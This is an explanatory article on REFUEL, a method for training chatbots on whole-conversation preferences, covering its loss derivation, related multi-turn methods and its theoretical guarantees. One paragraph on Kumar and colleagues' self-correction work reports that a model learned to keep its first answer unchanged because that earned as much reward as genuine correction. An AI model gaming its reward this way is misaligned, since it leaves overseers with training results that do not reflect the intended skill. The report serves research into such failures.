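# REFUEL: regressing the relative future for multi-turn RLHF

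## What goes wrong when a chatbot is trained one reply at a time?

REFUEL ("regressing the relative future") is a method for training a chatbot on preferences about whole conversations. Gao, Zhan and colleagues at Cornell, Princeton, Databricks, Carnegie Mellon and Harvard introduced it in *Regressing the Relative Future* (2024) and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. The chatbot holds a conversation, goes back to one of its turns, answers again, and continues both versions to the end. A scoring model rates the two finished conversations, and the difference between the ratings determines which of the two answers training makes more likely, and by how much.

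Most preference training at the time worked on single replies, and REFUEL is easiest to understand as a repair of that practice.

### Training on preferences

The standard practice is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used it to turn OpenAI's language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). First, hired labelers wrote example answers, which the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate. Labelers then compared different outputs for the same prompt. The researchers used these comparisons to train a reward model, a network that scores a reply to a given prompt, to give higher scores to the replies people preferred. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to adjust the language model until its replies scored well. Labelers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained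 this way to those of the original GPT-3, which is over a hundred times larger.

In this last step the language model is usually called the policy, written π: a rule that gives each possible reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ a probability. The policy does not simply chase reward. Training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score and the KL divergence measures how far the policy's reply probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The number β sets the price of moving. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, explain why the penalty matters: the reward model is accurate only on text like the text it learned from, and an unrestrained policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

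Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. It trains on stored pairs of replies, raising the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one, measured against the starting model.

REFUEL's direct ancestor is REBEL, from largely the same group. Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, kept the reward model but replaced the reinforcement-learning step with a regression, that is, with fitting a prediction to a number. Take one prompt $x$ and two replies, $y$ and $y'$, and let the reward model score both. REBEL's loss for this pair is

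$$\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\left(\ln\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_t(y|x)}-\ln\frac{\pi(y'|x)}{\pi_t(y'|x)}\right)-\bigl(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\bigr)\right)^2.$$

Here $\pi_t$ is the policy at the start of iteration $t$, π is the policy under training, and η sets the size of the step. The change in how strongly the policy favors $y$ over $y'$ should be proportional to the difference in their rewards. If $y$ scores two points higher and η is 0.5, the loss reaches zero when training has multiplied the odds of $y$ against $y'$ by about 2.7. If the two replies score the same, their relative odds should not change. The procedure then draws new replies from the updated policy and repeats.

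REBEL has no critic, a second network trained to predict future reward. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm for this job, does have one. Leaving out the critic causes little trouble for single replies, because each reply is scored as soon as it is complete and there is no future reward left to predict. In a conversation, a reply can be followed by more turns, so there is still future reward to predict.

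### A conversation as a decision process

Gao and colleagues describe dialogue in the REFUEL paper as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical setting for a series of choices with uncertain consequences. A user opens with a message $x_1$. The policy replies with $y_1$, the user responds with $x_2$, and so on until turn $H$, the last one. A turn is one user message together with the model's reply to it. At turn $h$ the state, written $s_h$, is the entire transcript so far, up to and including the message that awaits an answer. At the third turn, for example, it is

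$$s_3 = (x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2, x_3).$$

The action is the whole reply $y_h$. The user's next message is random, so the same reply may get a thank-you from one person and a complaint from another. The reward is a single number for the finished conversation, given only after turn $H$. Gao and colleagues take an existing reward model as given rather than making it part of the method.

DPO and REBEL cover only the single-turn case, $H=1$. To use them on dialogue, practitioners usually take a stored conversation, treat everything before the final reply as one long prompt, and train only that reply. Gao and colleagues point out that Rafailov and colleagues handled Anthropic's multi-turn dialogues this way. This approach is convenient because the existing training code runs unchanged, but it causes two separate problems.

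### Transcripts that the model did not write

The earlier replies in a stored conversation come from whatever model or person produced the dataset. Training on the final turn of a five-turn conversation teaches the model to write a good fifth answer after four answers by someone else. In use, the first four answers are its own, and they may be longer or vaguer than the stored ones, or contain mistakes that those didn't. This mismatch between the inputs in training and in use is called covariate shift.

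Gao and colleagues cite a precedent from imitation learning, where a program learns a task such as driving by copying an expert. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, start from an earlier result about how errors build up. Suppose the learner errs with probability $\varepsilon$ per step in the situations that the expert reached. Over $T$ steps, the expected number of mistakes can grow like $T^2\varepsilon$ in the worst case, rather than $T\varepsilon$, because one mistake can carry the learner into situations the expert never visited, where its training doesn't help and it may keep erring to the end. With a 1 percent error rate and 20 steps, that is up to 4 expected mistakes instead of 0.2.

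Their remedy, DAgger, lets the learner act and records the situations it gets into. The expert supplies the right action for each one, and the learner retrains on the growing collection. Mistakes then grow only in proportion to $T$, provided the expert could recover from a mistake within a few steps.

It is less clear how much of this applies to chatbots. In RLHF the model has no expert to copy, and the quadratic figure is a worst case. The conversations in the REFUEL experiments also run to at most five turns, so errors have little time to compound. Users can also correct a conversation that has gone wrong.

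Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) provide more direct evidence in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to revise its answers to mathematics problems, using stored examples that paired a wrong first attempt with a correct second one. As training went on, the model became better at correcting first attempts from the original model but markedly worse at correcting its own. There was a similar gap in programming, where the same kind of training raised the repair rate on another model's faulty programs from 47.3 to 59.8 percent. Yet when the trained model revised its own programs, its accuracy fell by 1.8 points between the first attempt and the second, whereas the untrained model had gained 3.0. The two programming figures come from different sets of problems, so the mathematics result is clearer evidence. It also closely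 matches the chatbot's situation, because the task stays the same and only the authorship of the earlier text changes.

### Replies that pay off later

Suppose a user asks for help with a tax form and does not mention a country. Asking which country is probably the best reply, but it doesn't itself help with the form. It helps a turn later, when the model can give the right answer instead of a generic one.

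In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) argue against rating replies one by one, using clarifying questions as an example. A rater who sees only a clarifying question and a direct answer can hardly tell which is better, because that depends on what the user says next and how the chatbot responds.

Besides failing to credit earlier replies, training on final replies discourages clarifying questions. No user message follows the last reply, so a clarifying question there will usually look like a failure to answer. The model learns to avoid such questions, and the same model writes the early replies. *ArCHer* (Zhou, Zanette and colleagues, 2024) describes the resulting behavior, in which an agent trained on single turns tries to settle the request at once and packs as much information as it can into its reply.

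Delayed credit is a different fault from covariate shift, and a cure for one leaves the other in place. A developer could have the policy generate the entire transcript and still train only the last reply. The mismatch would disappear, but the early turns would earn nothing. Or the developer could start from a stored transcript, pick any turn, and play the conversation to its end before scoring it. Early replies would then get their due, but in contexts that the policy did not produce. (Both half-measures serve as baselines in the REFUEL experiments.)

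Shani and colleagues tested whole-conversation feedback with a teacher model instructing a simulated student. A judge model preferred a teacher trained with RLHF on entire conversations to one trained on ratings of individual replies 82 percent of the time when the teachers had 3 billion parameters, but only 55 percent of the time when they had 770 million. Whole-conversation training still won when the researchers played out the conversation from both candidate replies before rating them, with a smaller judge preferring it 59 percent of the time. They attribute this to the ratings becoming outdated, because the ratings describe how a reply turns out under the old policy and training changes the policy. The student, the preference labels and the judges were all language models, so the experiment supports the argument about credit but doesn't show how large the gain would be with people.

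### Earlier multi-turn methods

By the autumn of 2024 several groups had built methods that train across turns. The methods differ mainly in how they estimate the value of a reply in the middle of a conversation. This value, called the Q-value, is the expected final reward if the model gives a certain reply in a certain state and then continues with its current policy.

Zhou and colleagues' method, ArCHer, trains a critic to estimate Q-values for whole replies. Training moves the estimate for each reply toward any immediate reward plus the estimated value of the state that follows, so a reward at the end affects the estimates for earlier turns. A second algorithm trains the policy token by token (a token is a word or piece of a word), using the critic's estimates where single-turn RLHF would use the reward model's scores. The critic can learn from old interactions, whereas PPO discards its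 data after each update. Zhou and colleagues considered this reuse essential because live exchanges with people or websites are slow and expensive. In Twenty Questions, a game of guessing a hidden word, PPO needed more than 100,000 samples to reach a score that ArCHer reached with fewer than 1,000. ArCHer requires two networks for Q-values and two for state values, plus slowly updated copies to keep the learning stable.

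Shani and colleagues' main algorithm uses no reward scores. A preference model, trained beforehand, compares two finished conversations, and the policy trains against itself to look for a Nash equilibrium, which here means a policy that no other policy beats on average. This approach suits preferences that no single score can represent. The algorithm still needs a critic, a value model that predicts at each turn how well the conversation will fare.

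Two methods for mathematics avoided the critic, in a setting where no user intervenes. Kumar and colleagues gave the model two attempts at a problem, with a fixed instruction between them to look for errors, and trained on the model's own attempts with a simple reinforcement-learning rule and an automatic answer checker. Accuracy on the second attempt rose from 41.4 to 64.4 percent. But training on self-generated text was not enough, because covariate shift was only one of two problems. The other was that the model first learned to give its best answer immediately and leave it unchanged, which earns as much reward on the training problems as real correction does. They had to add a preliminary training stage and a bonus for turning wrong answers into right ones.

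The method of Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, extends DPO to models that write code, read the interpreter's output and continue. Their loss adds up the policy's probability changes over all of its own turns and skips the interpreter's text. The derivation leaves one awkward term,

$$\sum_{h=1}^{H-1}\bigl[V(s_{h+1})-\mathbb{E}\,V(s_{h+1})\bigr],$$

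where $V(s)$ is the value of continuing from state $s$. Each summand measures luck: how much better the state that came up was than the average of those that could have. An interpreter returns the same output for the same code, so the term is zero. A person does not, and a conversation may then win because the user happened to ask something easy. Xiong and colleagues say outright that their loss is biased for chats with a human or another language model, and that the correction would require a value network.

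That brings back the critic, which Gao and colleagues wanted to avoid. They object that it takes up memory and makes training less stable, especially when the policy and the critic are both language models with billions of parameters. Their REBEL paper had already counted four large networks that PPO must hold at once (the policy, the reference policy, the critic and the reward model). These objections are weaker when the critic is small. ArCHer's main experiments used a modest text encoder, which was good enough for guessing games and online shopping, though open-ended chat may well require more. REFUEL does without a critic by continuing the conversation with the current policy to measure future reward. It therefore can't reuse old interactions as ArCHer does, and it needs a real or simulated user who is practical to consult afresh at every iteration.

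## How does REFUEL train on the future of a conversation?

To train the third reply of a five-turn chat, a developer needs to know how good that reply was, but the reward model scores only finished conversations. A critic would predict the reply's value. REFUEL instead estimates only the difference in value between two replies to the same message, which requires just finishing the conversation once from each reply and comparing their scores.

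### Deriving the loss

At iteration $t$ the aim is a new policy whose replies have high Q-values and which stays close to the current policy $\pi_t$:

$$\pi_{t+1}=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{h,\,s_h,\,y_h\sim\pi}\bigl[Q_h^{\pi_t}(s_h,y_h)\bigr]-\frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathbb{E}_{h,\,s_h}\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi(\cdot|s_h)\,\|\,\pi_t(\cdot|s_h)\bigr).$$

Here $h$ is a random turn, $s_h$ is a transcript that $\pi_t$ produced up to that turn, and $Q_h^{\pi_t}(s_h,y_h)$ is the Q-value of the reply $y_h$ when $\pi_t$ writes all later replies. (The published formula has $\pi_t$ generating $y_h$, which must be an error because the first term would then not depend on $\pi$.) The penalty measures distance from $\pi_t$, which changes during training, rather than from the original model as in ordinary RLHF. A larger $\eta$ weakens the penalty.

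For one state $s$ the problem has an exact solution. The probabilities $\pi(y|s)$ must sum to one, so add a Lagrange multiplier λ for that constraint, differentiate with respect to $\pi(y|s)$ and set the result to zero:

$$Q(s,y)-\frac{1}{\eta}\left(\ln\frac{\pi(y|s)}{\pi_t(y|s)}+1\right)-\lambda=0.$$

Solving for π gives

$$\pi_{t+1}(y|s)=\frac{\pi_t(y|s)\,e^{\eta Q(s,y)}}{Z(s)},\qquad Z(s)=\sum_{y}\pi_t(y|s)\,e^{\eta Q(s,y)}.$$

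The update multiplies each reply's old probability by an exponential of its Q-value, and dividing by $Z(s)$ makes the probabilities sum to one again. Nobody can compute this directly, since $Z(s)$ runs over every possible reply. But taking logarithms turns the formula around, by the same rearrangement that underlies DPO:

$$Q(s,y)=\frac{1}{\eta}\left(\ln Z(s)+\ln\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y|s)}{\pi_t(y|s)}\right).$$

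The troublesome term now stands alone, and it depends only on the transcript. Two replies $y$ and $y'$ to the same transcript share it, so subtraction removes it:

$$\frac{1}{\eta}\left(\ln\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y|s)}{\pi_t(y|s)}-\ln\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y'|s)}{\pi_t(y'|s)}\right)=Q(s,y)-Q(s,y').$$

Everything on the left is a probability that the language model can compute for any given text. The right side still holds two unknown Q-values, and this is where the rollouts come in. Let $\pi_t$ and the user continue from $y$ to the last turn and score the result. By the definition of a Q-value, that score is correct on average. Do the same, independently, from $y'$. The two scores differ by $D=r(s_{H+1})-r(s'_{H+1})$, where $s_{H+1}$ and $s'_{H+1}$ are the finished conversations. For the policy π in training, write

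$$f=\frac{1}{\eta}\ln\frac{\pi(y|s)\,\pi_t(y'|s)}{\pi(y'|s)\,\pi_t(y|s)}.$$

This is the left side of the last equation, with π in place of $\pi_{t+1}$ and the two logarithms merged into one. The loss for the pair is $(f-D)^2$.

A single rollout is a poor measurement, because the user's messages are random. Squared error tolerates this. For a fixed pair of replies,

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f-D)^2\bigr]=(f-\mathbb{E}[D])^2+\mathrm{Var}(D).$$

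The old policy and the user generate $D$, so training cannot change its variance. Training can lower the average loss only by moving $f$ toward $\mathbb{E}[D]$, the true difference in Q-values. REFUEL avoids the bias that Xiong and colleagues reported for their own multi-turn loss because its loss covers one turn, and later turns enter only as noise around the correct mean.

The argument assumes that there are multiple results to average. A long transcript will hardly ever occur twice in the training data, so the network has to pool the results of similar transcripts. If it memorized its training pairs instead, it would also learn the random variation in their results.

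When $H=1$, the state is just a prompt, the reply ends the conversation, and the formula is REBEL's loss. One of REBEL's two replies may come from a stored dataset, while REFUEL samples both from the current policy. Gao and colleagues add that other pairwise single-turn methods, such as DPO, could replace REBEL in REFUEL. DPO would use only which conversation scored higher, not by how much. In *MTSA*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) used the REFUEL loss to train chatbots to remain safe over several turns.

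### One iteration, step by step

The procedure, as the researchers ran it with a simulated user, goes as follows.

1. Take an opening message from a dataset. Choose a conversation length $H$ at random, then a turn $h$ between 1 and $H$.
2. Let the current policy and the user talk until turn $H$. The transcript up to the user's message at turn $h$ is the roll-in, the reply there is $y_h$, and the remainder is its rollout.
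3. Reset to turn $h$, sample a second reply $y'_h$, and play the conversation to turn $H$ again.
4. Score both finished conversations with the reward model.
5. Once the dataset is complete, minimize the loss over all pairs to get $\pi_{t+1}$.
6. Collect new conversations with $\pi_{t+1}$ and repeat.

Only the two replies at turn $h$ enter the loss. The earlier replies bring the conversation to a realistic state, and the later ones show where each of the two leads. Replies at other turns enter the loss when $h$ is randomly chosen to be one of those turns in other conversations.

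How often to collect new conversations is a practical choice, and Gao and colleagues chose differently in their two sets of experiments. With the simulated user, they ran two iterations of about 64,000 pairs each, in mini-batches of 128. One pass over each dataset takes about 500 updates, so by the end the model is learning from conversations produced by a noticeably older version of itself. In the other experiments, where the user's questions came from an existing dataset, they collected fresh data in batches of 32.

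The step size η was 100 in the first iteration with the simulated user and 10 in the second. Both values apply to reward scores that were not rescaled, so their effect depends on the scale of those scores. At η = 100, a reward difference of 0.01 multiplies the odds between two replies by 2.7.

### A two-turn example

Suppose a chat lasts two turns and opens with an ambiguous request. The policy is equally likely to ask a clarifying question or to guess what the user meant. If it asks, the finished conversation earns 1.0 with probability 0.6 and 0.5 with probability 0.4, so the question's Q-value is 0.8. If it guesses, the conversation earns 1.0 with probability 0.2 and 0.25 with probability 0.8, which gives a Q-value of 0.4. A pair that sets a question against a guess can turn out in four ways:

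| Reward after the question | Reward after the guess | Difference | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.12 |
| 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.32 |

None of these differences is 0.4, but their mean is. With η = 5, a model that fitted only the unlucky third case would cut the probability of asking from 0.5 to about 0.08. Over many pairs the squared error is lowest at 0.4, where the average loss is still 0.15, all of it noise. The odds of asking then grow by a factor of $e^{5\times0.4}\approx7.4$, and the probability of asking rises from 0.5 to about 0.88. (The choice of squared error matters here. Absolute error would settle on the median difference, 0.25, and the probability would reach only 0.78.)

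The values 0.8 and 0.4 hold only while the old policy writes the second reply. Half of the training pairs reset at turn 2, so training also improves that reply. If the model gets better at using the user's clarification, the value of asking for it rises above 0.8, and the next iteration has to measure the difference again.

### What a training pair costs

With the length fixed at five turns, the first conversation takes five model replies. The second starts at turn $h$ and takes $6-h$ replies, or three on average when $h$ is uniform. A pair therefore requires eight replies on average, six of which do not appear in the loss. The LT-MIXED baseline samples only two replies, both for the last turn of a stored transcript, and trains on them.

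Simulating the user also takes compute. The opening message comes from the dataset, so a five-turn pair requires six simulated user messages on average, while LT-MIXED requires none. The simulated user was Llama-3.1-70B-it, almost nine times the size of the 8-billion-parameter policy, and it had to write a one-sentence justification before each question. It may have used about as much compute as the policy. Conversations in that experiment were spread evenly between one and five turns, though, so the averages fall to five replies and three user messages per pair.

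*MICA* (2026), a method for emotional-support dialogue, rules out comparing replies from matched states at every turn because the number of rollouts would grow exponentially with the length of the dialogue. This is true of a full tree, where generating two replies at every state over five turns produces 62 replies. REFUEL branches only once per conversation, so the number of replies it generates grows in proportion to the conversation's length. However, each pair of conversations provides a comparison at only one turn.

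REFUEL saves memory by not using a critic. Gao and colleagues cite the memory a critic needs as their reason for not running PPO as a baseline, so they never measured whether a critic would have improved results enough to justify that memory.

Resetting the user to an earlier point in the conversation is harder than resetting the model, which only needs to be given the earlier transcript. A person who has already read and answered the first reply can't respond to the second as if that had never happened. The simulated user can, because it has no memory outside the transcript. Its prompt contains the dialogue so far and an instruction to pretend to be the user and ask the next question.

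Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Turn-wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*, give each simulated user a goal that the chatbot cannot see, such as a particular document the user wants written. The REFUEL simulator has no such goal to carry from one branch to the other, so after a reset, the user in one branch may want a worked solution while the user in the other wants a general explanation. These differences average out across pairs, but they make each pair noisier.

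### Later methods that learn the value instead

A company with a deployed chatbot is in the opposite position: it has plenty of real conversations and cannot rewind any of them. Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Policy Optimization*, built their method, IterPO, for this case. They deploy a policy, log its conversations, and label every reply with the discounted reward that its conversation went on to earn. A network then learns to predict the label from the transcript and the reply, which makes it an estimate of the Q-value. Finally it serves as the reward model for GRPO, a single-turn method that samples several replies to one prompt and favors those scoring above the group's average. The training loop contains no user, simulated or real. (An earlier version of the work, *Aligning LLMs Toward Multi-Turn Conversational Outcomes Using Iterative RLHF*, called the method Iterative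 GRPO and tried it on sales-style conversations.)

Jiang and colleagues tested IterPO on six negotiation games, with Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct playing both sides. Each of the four rounds used 400 logged conversations. The scores below are average rewards on scenarios held out of training, discounted by 10 percent per turn so that quicker deals count for more.

| Game | Untrained | Best rival method | IterPO |
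|---|---|---|---|
| Craigslist (price of a used item) | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Ultimatum (splitting a sum of money) | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Deal or No Deal (dividing books, hats and balls) | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| CaSiNo (dividing camping supplies) | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Job Interview (a five-issue job offer) | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Alliance (a five-issue joint project) | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

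IterPO came first in five games. Its margin in Craigslist is tiny, and the runner-up there was GRPO applied to each turn without considering later turns, so that result is weak evidence about long-term credit. Deal or No Deal provides better evidence, where the same GRPO method reached 0.58 and ArCHer 0.60. IterPO's training loop uses no simulator, but the logged conversations in these tests came from a language-model partner, so the method has not yet been shown to work on the messier logs of real customers.

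A learned Q-function can also only guess at scores for replies that the deployed policy rarely gives, because the logs contain little about them. REFUEL avoids this problem by playing out every reply it compares. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge the weakness and suggest varying the model's tone or reply length during data collection, though this complicates the estimate. They object that REFUEL needs paired rollouts for each state, but they did not compare their method with it.

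In *Turn-PPO*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) revisit the critic. They attribute PPO's trouble with multi-turn tasks to the usual practice of treating each token as a step. Within a reply, each step adds one token to the state, but between replies a block of outside text arrives at once, and a critic trained on both kinds of step learns an imprecise average. Their critic makes one prediction per turn, after reading the latest message from the environment, and every token in the reply gets the same credit.

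On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, this raised the average reward from 1.93 to 2.29 with a 3-billion-parameter model and from 2.90 to 3.74 with a 7-billion-parameter model, while GRPO training collapsed with both. On WebShop, a simulated online store, the gains over token-level PPO were between 0.01 and 0.03. Neither task involves conversation with a user. Li and colleagues do not cite REFUEL or compare against it.

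They criticize GRPO for giving every turn in a conversation the same credit and for relying on estimates from sampled conversations that are too noisy. Only the second criticism applies to REFUEL, because the two conversations in each of its pairs split at a known turn. Their experience with critics partly supports Gao and colleagues' worries about stability. They had to set the critic's learning rate at five to ten times the policy's, or training could stall or diverge.

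A critic may perform even worse with human-like users. Wang and colleagues argue that value models are hard to train when users with the same goal phrase it in different ways and react unpredictably. They use a simulated user during training and train a second language model on final outcomes, then compute each turn's credit from how far that model's probabilities have moved from those of a fixed reference model. This resembles REFUEL's log ratios but again requires an extra network. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) uses the user's next reaction as credit for the preceding exchange, together with the final task reward. This requires no extra replies or learned evaluator of turns, but a reaction can reflect only what the user has noticed so far.

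## What do the theorems guarantee, and under what conditions?

REFUEL turns a reinforcement-learning problem into a series of regressions. Gao and colleagues prove that if every regression succeeds, at least one of the resulting policies is good. They count a regression as successful if the new policy's log ratios predict the true difference in Q-values with a small mean squared error over pairs of replies that the old policy generates.

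### Theorem 1

Take any policy π* as a standard of comparison. It can be the best possible chatbot or just a decent one. After $T$ iterations, at least one policy $\pi_t$ among those trained falls short of π* by no more than

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_t)\;\le\;2CH\sqrt{\frac{\ln Y}{T}}\;+\;H\sqrt{\frac{C_s\,C_y\,\varepsilon}{2}}.$$

Here $J$ is a policy's expected final reward, $H$ the number of turns, and $Y$ the number of different replies the model could give at each turn. The regression error ε is the largest mean squared error at any iteration. $C$ is a ceiling on how far above or below average the fitted model rates any reply. (The theorem in the main text hides $C$ and $\ln Y$ in O-notation, and only the appendix gives them.)

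The two remaining symbols measure coverage. $C_s$ is the probability that π* reaches a transcript divided by the probability that $\pi_t$ does, maximized over all transcripts, turns and iterations. $C_y$ is the corresponding maximum for a single reply to a given transcript. If π* sometimes gives a reply that $\pi_t$ never gives, $C_y$ is infinite and the theorem provides no bound.

The bound's optimization term shrinks as $1/\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of iterations, so quadrupling the iterations halves it. The regression term, which depends on ε, does not shrink with more iterations, and only more accurate regressions reduce it. If the regressions were exact for every transcript and reply, REFUEL would carry out the ideal update derived earlier, and the optimization error would fall as $1/T$. Gao and colleagues call that assumption unrealistic, so they prove the slower rate.

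### The proof in four steps

The proof begins with the performance difference lemma, a standard identity. Write $V^\pi(s)$ for the average Q-value of the replies that π gives in state $s$, and $A^\pi(s,y)=Q^\pi(s,y)-V^\pi(s)$ for the advantage of a reply, that is, how much better it is than π's average. Then

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_t)=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{s_h,\,y_h\sim\pi^*}\bigl[A^{\pi_t}(s_h,y_h)\bigr].$$

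The gap in expected reward between π* and $\pi_t$ is the sum of the gains at each turn, averaged over conversations held by π*. The gain at a turn is how much more reward π*'s reply leads to than $\pi_t$'s average reply, if $\pi_t$ takes over afterwards.

The next step converts the regression error on pairs of replies into an error on single replies, because REFUEL fits the difference in value between two replies, while the lemma uses the value of one reply relative to the average. The two replies are drawn independently, so the difference between their errors has twice the variance of a single reply's error. A mean squared error of ε on pairs therefore implies a mean squared error of at most ε/2 on single replies, after subtracting each state's average error.

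Third comes a mirror-descent argument, which tracks how far $\pi_t$ is from π*. Let $\hat A_t$ be the advantage as the fitted model estimates it. The new policy is then exactly proportional to $\pi_t\,e^{\eta\hat A_t}$, and in every state

$$\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}[\hat A_t]\;\le\;\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_t)-\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_{t+1})+\eta^2C^2.$$

Whenever π* performs much better than the current policy, the update must move the policy noticeably closer to π* in KL divergence. This can happen only a limited number of times, because the divergence starts at no more than $\ln Y$ when the initial policy is uniformly random, and it can't fall below zero. Summing over all iterations and choosing $\eta=\sqrt{\ln Y/(C^2T)}$ gives the optimization term.

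The remaining error is the gap between estimated and true advantages. Training keeps this gap small on conversations generated by $\pi_t$, but the lemma averages it over conversations generated by π*. Switching to the π* conversations multiplies the squared error by at most $C_sC_y$, which produces the regression term.

The result bounds the average shortfall of the $T$ policies, so the best of them also satisfies the bound, though it may not be the last one. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, consider this a minor limitation for methods of this kind, because training already collects fresh data from each policy, and that data can be used to identify the one that scores highest.

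### What the bound amounts to for a chatbot

Gao and colleagues put no numbers into the bound, but their definitions allow some simple calculations. $C_s$ compares the probabilities of entire transcripts, which include the user's messages. Both policies talk to the same user, so the user's probabilities appear above and below the line and cancel:

$$\frac{\Pr(s_h\mid\pi^*)}{\Pr(s_h\mid\pi_t)}=\prod_{i=1}^{h-1}\frac{\pi^*(y_i|s_i)}{\pi_t(y_i|s_i)}.$$

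An unpredictable user therefore does not worsen coverage, but a longer conversation does. Suppose π* is at most twice as likely as $\pi_t$ to give any particular reply, and that some conversation reaches this ratio at every turn. Over five turns, $C_s$ is 16 and $C_sC_y$ is 32. Over twenty turns, $C_sC_y$ is $2^{20}$, about a million. To keep the regression term at 0.1, the root-mean-square error of the predicted differences would have to be 0.005 for five turns and 0.000007 for twenty.

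A ratio of two is also an optimistic assumption for replies of several hundred tokens. If π* makes each token of a 500-token reply 1 percent more likely, the ratio for the reply is about 145, and the product over five such replies is more than 60 billion.

These are worst cases, because the proof applies the largest ratio everywhere. Agarwal and colleagues avoid this in one of their theorems by measuring the error on the states that the comparison policy visits, and they remark that modern machine learning often transfers to new data much better than worst-case theory suggests. In the REBEL paper, Gao and colleagues call the extension to such measures straightforward. Using such a measure would remove the exponential factor, but it would require assuming that the regression generalizes to π*'s conversations, which is what coverage is meant to ensure.

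For the optimization term, the mirror-descent step uses the inequality $e^x\le1+x+x^2$, which holds for $x\le1$, so the step requires $\eta C\le1$. With the prescribed η, this means $T\ge\ln Y$. Replies in the main experiment could be up to 1,024 tokens long, and Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so $\ln Y\approx1{,}024\times11.76$. The condition therefore requires about 12,000 iterations, but the experiment ran only two.

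Even 12,000 iterations would not give a useful bound. When the regressions are exact, the performance difference lemma alone limits the shortfall to $CH$, and the optimization term exceeds $CH$ until $T$ is greater than $4\ln Y$, about 48,000.

Much of this comes from the uniformly random starting policy, and in practice nobody starts preference training from a model that outputs random tokens. The random start also worsens the regression term. The maximum that defines $C_y$ includes the first policy, so $C_y$ is at least $Y$ times the probability of π*'s most likely reply, which is extremely large for any sensible chatbot.

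Starting from a pretrained model can strengthen the guarantee. The REBEL proof contains the term $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_0)$, where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, before replacing it with its upper limit $\ln Y$. Keeping the KL term makes the required number of iterations depend on how far $\pi^*$ is from the starting model, and this distance may be far smaller than $\ln Y$. In the experiments with stored user questions, REFUEL's policy ended at a KL divergence of about 18 from its starting model on Anthropic's dialogues. Collecting fresh data for every 32 of the 156,000 training dialogues gave about 4,900 iterations. For a comparison policy at a similar distance, and with the step size that the proof prescribes, the optimization term would be about $0.12\,CH$, well below the trivial limit. The main experiment had only two iterations, so the theorem is still uninformative there unless $\pi^*$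 is extremely close to the starting model.

The bound $C$ is a further assumption that bounded rewards do not guarantee. It limits the fitted model's estimates for every transcript and reply, including those absent from training, whereas ε controls only an average. If a network's estimate is badly wrong for one rare reply, ε can still be small while $C$ is huge.

### When can the regressions succeed?

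Theorem 1 assumes that ε is small. More data can reduce ε only as far as the policy class (the set of policies the network can represent) allows. If the ideal next policy is far from every policy in the class, the regression fails no matter how many conversations it uses.

Classical theory handles this with an assumption called policy completeness. For every policy in the class, the class must also contain the improved policy that always picks the reply with the highest Q-value. Containing the best policy isn't enough, because the algorithm has to reach it through intermediate policies. In *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari (2025) prove that two classical algorithms can fail when the class contains the best policy but isn't policy complete. One of them, policy search by dynamic programming, trains the last step first and works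 backwards. It can fail even in a two-step problem.

Gao and colleagues use a weaker condition, approximate policy completeness. The improved policy is now REFUEL's own ideal update, and the policy class must contain a policy close to it on average, with remaining error $\varepsilon_\Pi$. When measuring this error, one can replace the update's normalizing factor $Z(s)$ with any positive function of the state.

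That freedom is the basis of their main theoretical claim, that REFUEL succeeds under a weaker condition than earlier methods. Their point of comparison is natural policy gradient (NPG), which limits each step by how much the policy's probabilities change rather than by how much its weights change. They make the comparison for log-linear policies, where a reply's probability is proportional to $e^{\theta^\top\phi(s,y)}$, with φ a fixed list of numerical features and θ the trained weights. The NPG condition they cite requires a weighted sum of the features to fit the Q-values:

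$$\min_{w}\ \mathbb{E}\bigl[(Q(s,y)-w^\top\phi(s,y))^2\bigr]\le\varepsilon.$$

For REFUEL the corresponding condition is

$$\min_{w,\,g}\ \mathbb{E}\bigl[(Q(s,y)-w^\top\phi(s,y)-g(s))^2\bigr]\le\varepsilon_\Pi,$$

where $g$ can be any function of the state, however complicated. REFUEL never has to learn $g$, because $g(s)$ cancels within each pair just as $Z(s)$ did in the derivation of the loss. If some requests are so hard that every reply to them scores badly, for example, the features do not need to express this.

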